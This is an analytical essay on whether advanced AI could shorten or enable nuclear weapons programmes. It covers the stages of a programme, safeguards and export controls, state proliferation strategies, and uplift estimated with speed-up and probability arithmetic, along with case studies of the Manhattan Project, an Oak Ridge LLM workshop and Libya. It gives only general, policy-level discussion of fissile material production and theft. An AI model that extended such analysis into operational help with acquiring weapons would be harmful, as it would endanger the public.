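# Could Advanced AI Help States or Groups Build Nuclear Weapons?

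## The stages of a nuclear weapons programme and the AI systems in question

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that do not have them. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. It is an open question whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make it easier, faster or cheaper for a tenth state, or a terrorist group, to build a nuclear weapon. In April 2026, more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may change nuclear and biological risks (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change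 Accordingly*).

Specialists disagree about whether advanced AI could help states or groups build nuclear weapons, largely because AI supplies knowledge and planning, while the scarce input has usually been physical. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Getting enough of it is the most significant technological barrier to a weapon, according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that draws on interviews with 32 experts. While the 2015 nuclear deal still capped Iran's stocks, the Arms Control Association judged in *Iran and the Steps to Building Nuclear Weapons* that Iran probably already knew how to make a weapon, and that this made the deal's verifiable limits on material all the more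 vital. A chatbot that could explain weapon physics would have added little to what Iran's scientists knew.

But making the material also takes expertise, because engineers have to design, build and run the plants. Several of the experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, would make that work easier, especially in clandestine uranium enrichment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) go further. They think that large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, may soon replace some of the skilled people a programme has had to recruit. In their worst case, such systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They also report a reply from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb AI into a nuclear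 programme, much as complexity and weak institutions slowed their use of earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who use it well, and they point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of military drone operations. The analogy shows how fast a cheap tool can move from civilian to military use, but it is weaker evidence about a programme whose slowest step is building and running an industrial plant.

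### The treaty, the inspectors and export controls

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a report by the US Congressional Research Service, explains that Article II bars every other member from making or otherwise obtaining nuclear weapons. These other members also accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from civilian use. Inspectors visit declared sites, install seals and cameras, and review operating records. After 1991, when the world learned that Iraq had run a large secret programme that safeguards had mostly missed, the IAEA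 gained broader inspection powers in states that consent to them.

Export controls are the other main barrier. Governments require a licence to export sensitive materials and equipment, many of which also have ordinary industrial uses. These controls work best on steps that are hard enough to limit the progress of the whole programme. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, says that steps that are fairly easy, or that rely on widely available know-how and equipment, are poor candidates for control. If AI made a hard step easy, it would weaken the case for controlling that step.

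### From fissile material to a working arsenal

A nuclear weapons programme has six stages: fissile material, weapon design, precision manufacture, testing, delivery, and command and control.

Fissile material is obtained either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel, which chemically separates out the plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to less than 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). How long enrichment takes depends on the plant's capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium fed into it. One of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees stressed that fuelling a single large power reactor for a year takes many times the enrichment work of a single weapon,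 so a plant well below industrial size could be enough for a small arsenal.

Weapon design determines how the device will produce a runaway chain reaction in its fissile material. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, notes that the underlying science is old and well documented in the open literature, while specific design information remains classified. Design is the first step of weaponisation, the work of turning fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon. Weaponisation can take place in small laboratories, and it is much harder for outsiders to observe than a plant that produces fissile material.

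Precision manufacture turns the design into parts that fit and function together. Nuclear processes are sensitive to tiny errors, and the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from one another and never fully write down. The experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental gains in non-nuclear components, but were sceptical about the most specialised parts, such as plutonium pits, the cores of many weapons.

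Testing ranges from computer simulation and laboratory experiments to a full nuclear explosion. Allison and Herzog observe that simulation can increasingly do work that once required great human effort or a full-scale test. Bajema and Zarka argue that a design that looks promising in simulation may still fail when built. They can both be right, because simulations are most trustworthy where earlier experiments have checked them, and a new proliferator has few such experiments.

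Delivery means getting the weapon to its target, by aircraft or missile in most arsenals. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, is responsible for the explosive package, and the Pentagon is responsible for the missile or bomber. They develop the two parts together because the design of each limits the design of the other. Flight tests follow, using replicas that contain no fissile material.

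Command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications a government uses to keep its weapons ready and prevent their unauthorised use. The weapons must always work on a valid order and never go off otherwise, a requirement specialists call "always/never". Shaw and colleagues describe meeting this requirement across large and dispersed arsenals as a monumental technological accomplishment.

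Some stages of a programme can overlap. Designers can work while an enrichment plant is still accumulating material, and missile engineers can work alongside them if the two teams keep exchanging requirements. A government can plan its chain of command years before it has a warhead. But a programme cannot finish a core until it has the material, or detonate a device until it has built one. Time that AI saves on one stage therefore shortens the whole programme only if no other stage is holding it up.

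### One crude device, or an arsenal

The work a nuclear weapons programme requires depends on its goal as well as its starting point. In January 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that Iran would need "about a year" to produce a nuclear weapon and possibly one to two years more to fit it into a delivery vehicle. The following month the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that even the weapon would likely take longer than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012) records both estimates and adds that they apparently assumed Iran would use declared plants, whereas it would probably have used covert ones. The figures are old and their assumptions were shaky, but by Panetta's estimate, turning a device into a deliverable weapon could take as long as producing the device, or longer. An arsenal requires still more work, because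 a state must produce weapons repeatedly, maintain them and control them.

A state usually wants that arsenal because it hopes to deter an adversary for decades. It has territory, a budget, industry and universities, and it can order people to work on the problem for years. A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, might settle for one crude device. It would then not need missiles, a maintained stockpile or most of the apparatus of command, but it would still have to obtain fissile material with few specialists, no industrial base and police forces looking for the group. Bajema and Zarka point out that conventional weapons are far easier to acquire, use and control. Most violent groups stick to methods they know, and the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed complained that risk analysts credit such groups with more inventiveness than history supports.

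### How states go about it

States have pursued the bomb in different ways, and their choice of strategy affects what help they would want. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedging into three variants and uses a sequence of questions to explain which strategy a state chooses. Shaw (2022) sets out these questions in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book.

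A state that faces no acute security threat may still develop relevant technology and leave the option of a weapon open. Narang calls this technical hedging, and gives Argentina and Brazil as examples in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear — and why some do not*. A state that does face such a threat, but has a formal security guarantee from a great power, tends towards insurance hedging, meaning it shortens the time it would need to build a weapon in case the guarantee fails, as Japan has done. If a threatened state has no such guarantee, its course depends on domestic politics. Without a national consensus for the bomb, it becomes a hard hedger, as Sweden and Switzerland were, and stays close to having a weapon without building one.

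Once a consensus exists, the state moves to active pursuit. If nobody can stop it by force or sanctions, it sprints, as the United States and Russia did. A more vulnerable state may find shelter with a major power that needs it for other reasons. The United States sheltered Pakistan in this way after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it cared more about opposing the Soviet Union than about Pakistan's centrifuges. The rest hide, and expect what Narang calls "a violent fate if discovered". He predicts that many future proliferators will be hiders, because most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable to attack or economic pressure.

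If he is right, AI assistance matters most when it lets a programme stay small and employ few people. A sprinter already has people and money, so it would mainly gain time. A hedger would get from the decision to a weapon faster, perhaps without breaking any rule in the meantime.

Shaw notes that Narang's typology is based only on states that explored nuclear weapons, so it does not cover the majority that never did. Allison and Herzog argue that governments once deterred by complexity may come to see a bomb as feasible when AI lowers the technical barriers. The typology is least useful for these governments. Bajema and Zarka put more weight on intent, and regard political will, strategic calculation and tolerance of risk as decisive even when the technical work gets easier.

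### Four kinds of help from AI

The term "AI" covers systems that would be useful to a weapons programme in quite different ways. Public debate is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The most familiar use of AI is answering questions. A language model can search, summarise and explain open technical literature much faster than a person working through a library. Bajema and Zarka see this quicker access to published knowledge and standard procedures as the main value of AI for non-state groups and less capable states. Models also make false statements that sound plausible, and an untrained reader may not catch them. Many of the experts in Bajema and Zarka's study said that anyone who needs AI for the basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers. Developers also train and filter their models to refuse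 dangerous requests.

AI can also run the programs that engineers have used for decades to simulate heat, stress and airflow. AI adds the ability to propose designs, set up the simulations, interpret the results and repeat the process many times. This helps most when the user can write a sound specification and recognise a bad result, so it is mainly a tool for states or groups that already employ engineers.

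An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, planning the steps, using websites and other software, and correcting its course as it goes. A weapons programme could use an agent to do some of the routine coding, analysis and project planning that occupies junior staff. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. That work is skilled, but it is done entirely on a computer. For physical work, an agent can order parts or write instructions for a machinist, but a person still has to do the machining.

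Developers train specialised scientific models on curated data from a single field, where the models can outperform people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Such models are expensive to build and limited by the quality of their data, and the relevant nuclear data are scarce, proprietary or classified. Advanced states could train a model on their own records, but a newcomer has none. Allison and Herzog concede that the market is unlikely to supply the missing tools, because companies build task-specific AI to meet commercial demand. But they worry that general models avoid this problem. A company that trains a model to be good at mathematics, coding and science, because those skills sell, also unintentionally gives it some competence in weapons-relevant subjects.

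*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks by the administrator of the NNSA, describes a project at the US weapons laboratories named Aires Tide. In the project, a commercial frontier model was the principal designer of a flight test vehicle, an 11-foot cone that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Engineers gave the model specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and it generated thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, narrowed these down. Engineers and the model then refined the design repeatedly, people made the final choice, and a very large 3D printer produced the body.

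This is impressive but still some distance from a bomb. The vehicle is not a weapon, and the laboratories had decades of expertise, classified computers and a supplier whose staff spent most of a year installing the model. The administrator writes that nobody can simply ask AI for a nuclear weapon design and expect to get anything useful. His article praises his own agency's project and gives no independent evaluation.

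Aires Tide also shows why capability alone is not enough to judge how much AI helps. The relevant measure is uplift, which is what an actor can achieve with AI beyond what it could achieve with other available tools, such as textbooks, search engines, hired consultants and ordinary design software. The NNSA could build test vehicles before the project, at $1–2 million each, and its administrator suggests that developing them in-house may cut the cost of a flight test about tenfold. But that comparison combines the effects of AI, 3D printing and working in-house, so AI's share of any saving is unknown.

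Uplift also varies with the user. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for gains by novices and call experts' gains "raising the ceiling". They expect those who already have expertise and resources to benefit more, and describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Their view rests on interviews, a workshop and a survey in which 20 to 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. It is informed opinion rather than measurement, and it dates from September 2025, before the models behind the 2026 examples. Bajema and Zarka expected their assessment to become outdated. They write that AI could take on much more of the work if it gains capable robots, or if frontier models come to match human knowledge in every field.

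## How help with one stage changes the time and odds of the whole

AI would help with some of the work in a weapons programme and leave the rest as it was. How much that shortens the programme depends on how big the affected part is and how it fits with the other parts. Computer engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. The formula they use, Amdahl's law, works for any job whose steps follow one another. Let p be the share of the total time that goes on the affected work, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

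1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the share of the original time that the help doesn't affect, and p/s is what remains of the share it shortens. Suppose, for illustration, that AI affects 10 per cent of a programme's work. If it makes that work twice as fast, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of 1.05. If AI does that work instantly, s is infinite, p/s falls to zero and the factor is 1/0.9, or 1.11, so a ten-year programme would still take nine years.

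| Share of time affected (illustrative) | That work becomes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Doubling the speed of 30 per cent of the work saves the programme more time than finishing 10 per cent of it instantly. So a model that improves at work it already did well may matter less than a clumsier one that can take on a new kind of work. Economic history gives this some support. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over new tasks, 87 per cent of American business's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The result is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they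 call heroic.

The formula allows for large gains if AI speeds up enough of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20 per cent of a project's time. Making that stage twenty times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. But the paper adds that AI agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking, which would raise the affected share above 20 per cent.

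### Evidence from software and biomedicine

Software developers have used AI heavily for several years, so economists can measure how much its help with writing code increases the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the full set of AI tools, the number of code changes a developer saved rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and the number of finished releases by only 30 per cent. They attribute the smaller gains to later stages, such as reviewing code, which people still do at their old pace. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them.

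A gain at one stage would probably shrink even more by the end of a weapons programme, because much of the work does not happen on a computer. This is an inference, and Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not apply to other fields. The effects also grew with each generation of tools, and a 30 per cent increase in releases is still substantial.

Biomedical research is a closer analogy, since it mixes desk work with laboratory work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate that the AI of the time could roughly double the speed of research. They think future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. A project that divided its time equally between the two would then become 40 times faster. But if a tenth of its time went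 on waits that nobody can shorten, such as for cells to grow, and the rest was split equally, it would become only about eight times faster. Building a plant and accumulating material in it also involve such waits.

The figures of 25 and 100 are unreliable upper bounds. Several of the largest speed-ups in the literature that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed compare a machine's running time with a rough estimate of how long people take. One protein-engineering project took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to twelve. The project's team thought that continuous operation could cut this to a week or two. The eight senior researchers Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. All eight also named the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as a critical bottleneck, which is similar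 to Montgomery's doubt about states and their nuclear programmes.

### Stages that run side by side

Amdahl's law applies to work done one stage after another. Some stages of a weapons programme can overlap, so the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, determines its total duration. In a hypothetical programme, producing the material takes eight years and the weapon work takes four. If both start on the same day and a final year of integration can begin only when both have finished, the programme takes nine years.

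If AI halves the weapon work, from four years to two, the programme still takes nine years because the designers have to wait for the material. If AI instead cuts the material work by a quarter, from eight years to six, the programme takes seven years.

Faster material production can also save only so much time. In the invented programme, the weapon work takes four years, so cutting the material work below four years still leaves a programme of five years. Help with both branches can therefore save more time than the total saved by helping with each alone. Cutting the material work from eight years to two saves four years and halving the weapon work saves none, but doing both saves six.

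The time AI saves depends as much on a state's starting point as on the help it gets. A hedging state that already holds enough material does not have to wait for a plant. Its programme consists of four years of weapon work and one year of integration, so if AI halves the weapon work, the total falls from five years to three. The same help saves no time for a state starting from scratch, because that state still has to wait for its plant.

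Analysts have used the critical path to study how outsiders could slow a programme. In *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) modelled a contest between a proliferator, which wants a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible, and an opponent with limited means of delaying it. The proliferator sees each of the opponent's moves and rearranges its work to minimise the delay. A proliferator could also rearrange its work around AI. If AI reduces the number of people needed for weapon design, managers can move the others to the plant, though people who write simulations may not have the skills needed there.

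In practice, nobody knows beforehand how long each task will take. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, study a similar contest in which the proliferator can only minimise the expected duration. With this uncertainty, help with the shorter branch has some value. Suppose the weapon work has a four-in-five chance of taking four years and a one-in-five chance of taking ten. The programme then lasts 9.4 years on average. If AI halves the weapon work in both cases, the programme takes nine years either way, so the average saving is about five months. All of that saving comes from preventing the delay in the ten-year case.

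### The chance that every step works

A programme can also fail altogether. Suppose it has four essential steps, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.108, or about 11 per cent. If AI raises the third step's chance from 0.3 to 0.45, the overall chance rises by half, to 0.162, or about 16 per cent.

This result holds whether or not the improved step lies on the critical path. In the nine-year programme, faster weapon work saved no time, but if the same help also made that work more likely to succeed, it would raise the whole programme's odds of success by the same proportion.

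Help with a step can raise the overall chance of success more when that step is less likely to succeed. Making the step with a 0.9 chance certain raises the overall chance from 0.108 to 0.12. Making the step with a 0.3 chance certain raises it to 0.36, more than three times the original figure. AI therefore improves the odds most when it is good at the steps where a programme is weakest.

Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* analyses jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. It concludes that automating one task changes the return from automating the others, partly because workers can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks. Rating AI's usefulness at each stage and averaging the ratings would miss this effect.

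Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. In practice, good management helps every step, while sabotage or sanctions can harm every step. Suppose two steps each have an even chance of success. If they are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time. If both depend entirely on whether the programme is well run, they succeed or fail together, so both succeed half the time. AI could add another common cause, because a team that relies on one model throughout may make the same mistake in several steps.

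A failed attempt need not end a programme, so faster attempts can improve the odds of success. Suppose a state has four years to complete a step, and each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success. If AI cuts each attempt from two years to one, the state can try four times instead of twice, which raises its chance of at least one success from 51 to 76 per cent. A terrorist group with one stolen batch of material, however, may be able to try only once.

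Analysts have done this kind of multiplication for nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn's 2006 model, which the British American Security Information Council summarises in BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, includes two plausible terrorist groups, each with a 30 per cent chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon, and further factors for how the group goes about it. These inputs are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably pick values several times higher or lower. Even if AI doubled one factor, the change might be smaller than the existing disagreement about its value.

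### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

Spending on the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs shows how its stages compared in cost, though not in time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the research behind Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit* (1998), puts the total at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the day up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, took about 63 per cent. Hanford, which produced plutonium in Washington state, took about 21 per cent, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

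If an AI had done all the work of Los Alamos for free, the Manhattan Project would have cost 4 per cent less. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, uses the same figures to argue that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. He quotes the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein writes that Germany's wartime scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to an industrial programme.

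The Manhattan Project is a weak guide to other programmes. The Americans did not know which method would work, so they paid for several at once. They built three enrichment plants using different processes, produced plutonium, and set up heavy-water plants in case the Hanford reactors could not use graphite. A later programme could choose a single route. If the Americans had paid only for Hanford and Los Alamos, the laboratory's share of the cost would have been 16 per cent instead of 4. This calculation is crude, because Los Alamos worked on both uranium and plutonium bombs, but it shows how much the laboratory's share depends on what else a programme buys.

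The Manhattan Project was also building plants to make more than a handful of bombs. Wellerstein calculates that about 73 per cent of the money went on plant, by which he means construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by four devices and gets an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. The next bomb would have cost far less, because the factories already existed. The figures leave out what the Army Air Forces spent on modifying bombers and training crews to deliver the bombs.

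Cost is also a poor measure of time. A government at war will spend heavily to save months, and a laboratory with 4 per cent of the budget can delay the whole programme. Later programmes have differed widely in how long they took. The safest lesson from the Manhattan Project is that making the fissile material was by far the largest expense, and that help with weapon design alone would barely have reduced it.

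Allison and Herzog, who are among the more worried writers on AI and proliferation, accept a version of this point. Their mathematical model of the contest between proliferators and inspectors caps what proliferators can achieve, because limits on material would bind "even with superintelligent design aids". The level of the cap is their own assumption. AI might also help engineers design and run the plants. It would then affect a larger share than Los Alamos's 4 per cent, although people would still have to build the plants and make the equipment.

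### Choosing the right comparison

Uplift is the speed-up or gain in odds compared with what the same people could do with the other tools and experts available to them. Suppose a survey of the technical literature would take 100 days in a library, 40 with a search engine and good textbooks, and 20 with an AI model. The model makes the work twice as fast. Comparing it with the library alone would give a fivefold speed-up, which wrongly includes the time saved by the search engine and textbooks.

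The same mistake exaggerates AI's effect on the odds. In the four-step example, suppose the team's chance at one step is 0.3 with no outside help, 0.4 with search engines and textbooks, and 0.45 with AI. AI then raises the chance of completing all four steps from 0.144 to 0.162, which is an improvement of an eighth, whereas comparing AI with no outside help would suggest an improvement of a half. If a hired expert would have raised the chance at that step to 0.5, AI adds nothing for a team that can find one.

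Many teams cannot get help from an expert, who may refuse, demand a great deal of money or go to the police. A comparison between a model and other sources of help should therefore include only the help that a particular group could realistically get. A model that is worse than a good consultant might still provide uplift to an isolated group.

Published sources also cover some subjects better than others. Wellerstein explains that the official American accounts of the bomb dwelt on the physics, which scientists in many countries already knew, and left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how of the plants. A model that explains the physics therefore adds little to what is already available. It would help more if it could supply the rest, but a model trained mostly on published text starts with many of the same gaps.

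The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same task and let only one use the model, as researchers have done in biology. However, it can be hard to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI. Demirer and colleagues matched AI users with developers from a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The measured effect can also be negative. They cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

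### A novice group and a state with a nuclear industry

A report that AI "triples" someone's chances of building a nuclear weapon is of little use without the starting figure. Suppose a novice group's chances at the four steps are 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives it a one in 2,000 chance of completing all of them. If AI triples the third figure to 0.3, the overall chance also triples, to about one in 670, but that is a rise of only a tenth of a percentage point. Now suppose a state with a nuclear industry has chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, or about 62 per cent overall. If AI raises the third figure to 0.9, the state's overall chance rises by an eighth, or almost eight percentage points, to about 69 per cent.

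The group could improve a lot at the steps where it lacks knowledge, but its weakest step in this example has a 0.05 chance of success. If that step is getting fissile material, a better explanation of physics does not change that chance.

A technologically advanced state, by contrast, has little basic knowledge to gain from AI. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten such NPT members that know how to run the complete fuel cycle, from uranium to separated plutonium, and have not built weapons. AI could still save their engineers labour and time, and those engineers are well placed to catch its mistakes. This is one reason to take seriously Bajema and Zarka's expectation that experts will gain more than novices. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, but this doesn't necessarily contradict that expectation, because less active developers are not necessarily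 less skilled, and all the developers could already write software.

A state with money, universities and patience but no nuclear industry falls between these two cases. It has room to improve at several steps, it would struggle to recruit whole teams of foreign specialists, and it can try again after a failure. By this arithmetic, it could gain more from AI than either of the others if the help extends to building and running the plants that make fissile material.

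## Obtaining fissile material by production or theft

There is no legal market in fissile material for bombs, so a state that wants nuclear weapons normally has to produce its own. A terrorist group has no realistic way to do that and would have to steal material that a state had already made. AI would therefore have to help a state's engineers build and run an industry, or help a small group overcome the security around an existing stock.

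### Why production takes years

Producing fissile material requires a series of plants, each of which uses the output of the one before it. On the uranium route, miners dig up the ore, a mill concentrates it, and a chemical plant converts the concentrate into a form that an enrichment plant can use. On the plutonium route, a reactor irradiates uranium fuel, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium. A state that has an enrichment plant therefore still needs a supply of converted uranium.

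The plants also need specialised equipment, much of it subject to export controls. Most enrichment today uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant needs many running together for long periods. The fuel handled in reprocessing is so radioactive that operators must work remotely, behind heavy shielding. Operators of both kinds of plant learn partly by practice, and even a skilled crew has to wait while the material slowly accumulates. Allison and Herzog note that inspectors have long concentrated on this stage because it slows a weapons programme and gives warning that one exists.

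Even rich and experienced countries have struggled with enrichment. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes an American attempt to enrich uranium with lasers, which cost more than $2 billion over 27 years. The United States Enrichment Corporation, a private company that the government had created, abandoned it in 1999. In 2003 the company also gave up on an Australian laser process, which it judged too expensive to commercialise, and turned to centrifuges. A weapons programme would have it easier in one respect, because it would not need to sell its uranium at a competitive price. But few new proliferators could match the money and expertise behind the American programme.

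### The case for AI in the plant

*AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, made an early case that AI could help produce fissile material. It reviewed uses of AI in ordinary industry that might carry over to enrichment and reprocessing, and concluded that AI could raise output, cut costs and make the work safer. AI could help by predicting equipment failures in time to prevent them, and by modelling processes to find better ways of running them. The article argued that AI had the most potential for discovering new methods and materials, but identified few applications of this kind that were ready for nuclear work.

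He and Degtyarev wrote mostly about specialised software that learns from machine readings, which has little in common with a chatbot. One use they cite, on enrichment equipment, was published in 2002, so a capable state could have had this kind of help long before frontier models existed. Today's AI provides uplift only where it improves on this older software.

Suppose a plant would take four years to accumulate the material for a first weapon, and that breakdowns stop it for a fifth of that time. If AI improves maintenance enough to halve the stoppages, the plant runs for 90 per cent of the time instead of 80 and finishes in 4 × 0.8/0.9, or about 3.6 years, which saves about five months. Better maintenance would save no time for a state that spends ten years failing to get its first plant to work.

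He and Degtyarev say their claim depends on the software having data from the machines it monitors. A newcomer has no such data until its own plant is running, and by then it has overcome much of the difficulty. It might get data from a supplier or a friendly state, so He and Degtyarev want governments to control transfers of production data, including data from civil plants. They think governments cannot control the algorithms because these are already available worldwide.

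Allison and Herzog write that large language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactor modelling and reprocessing. This would matter more to a newcomer, because a model trained on published literature could offer technical support at the design stage, before a plant exists to supply any data. They cite Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy*, a report on a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. None of the workshop's 14 projects dealt with enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, so the report is useful evidence about how well language models do nuclear engineering in general, but only indirect evidence for their claim about making fissile material.

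### A day of tests at Oak Ridge

At the workshop on 1 May 2025, six fusion teams and eight fission teams spent the day applying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models to problems in civil nuclear research.

The models did best at the start of a project. One team gave ChatGPT its brainstorming notes and a list of its members' specialities. The model split the work into tasks and suggested who should do each one, and the team had a coherent concept paper within a few hours. Another team got a complete plan and budget for a series of reactor experiments, although the plan lacked technical detail. Most teams found the models very good at summarising literature and identifying gaps in it.

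One project came close to the maintenance prediction He and Degtyarev had in mind. The team used AI-generated models to predict how far a material had degraded from acoustic and strain readings, and reported a good fit, with an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The team had trouble getting usable Python code and warned that the results needed extensive checking.

The models did much worse at detailed engineering. No team got code that was ready to use. One team asked ChatGPT to write input files for simulating a power reactor with software under US export control. Even with user manuals and simple examples, it produced files that were very far from working. Another team hoped for new alloys for fusion reactors but got a ranking of five known materials. In other projects, the models gave wrong values for physical quantities or cited the wrong papers.

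Some of the errors were hard to spot. One team asked how to turn laser scans of a building into geometry for a radiation simulation and received a plausible outline of an approach that researchers had already discarded because it failed on non-public data. An expert who knew this could move on at once, but a novice might have spent weeks on it. Almeldein and colleagues credit the workshop's successes to experts who knew what to ask for and used the models to supplement physics-based methods. Prasanna Balaprakash, head of a data and AI section at the laboratory, said in ORNL's own account that the day "reaffirmed the essential role of domain expertise and curated data".

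Models have improved a great deal at programming since May 2025, so the coding failures are the least likely to have lasted. The data problems are harder to fix, because even a more capable model cannot read a restricted manual or a plant's private records unless somebody provides them. A state with a nuclear industry could provide them to a model on its own computers, and Almeldein and colleagues recommend that American laboratories do the same.

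We cannot tell from the workshop how much the models helped, because the teams judged their own results after a single day and no team worked on the same problems without AI. Since then, Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) has described a doctoral student, Zavier Ndum Ndum, who is building tools that let a language model gather nuclear knowledge and run simulations. The industry's first steps have been more modest. According to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Diablo Canyon in California was the first American nuclear power plant to use generative AI, and its models speed up document search and analysis.

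### Libya's purchases

Libya tried for two decades to buy the knowledge and equipment to build a uranium bomb. Its programme helps test whether a lack of information held it back, because it obtained a great deal of information and still had no working plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) is the fullest official account.

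Libya had no trouble getting raw uranium. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, but it never managed to convert the concentrate on any useful scale into a form suitable for enrichment. In 1982 it bought a basic design for a conversion plant from a Belgian firm but did not build the plant. In 1986 it bought a modular plant from a Japanese company, assembled part of it and never operated it.

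Libya had no more success with enrichment. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but by Libya's account they had not produced a working one by the time he left. At a meeting in January 1984, A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who later ran a clandestine network selling nuclear technology, offered to sell Libyan officials centrifuge technology. They declined because they thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great for their country. Libya bought information from Khan a few years later but concluded that it was not worth the price.

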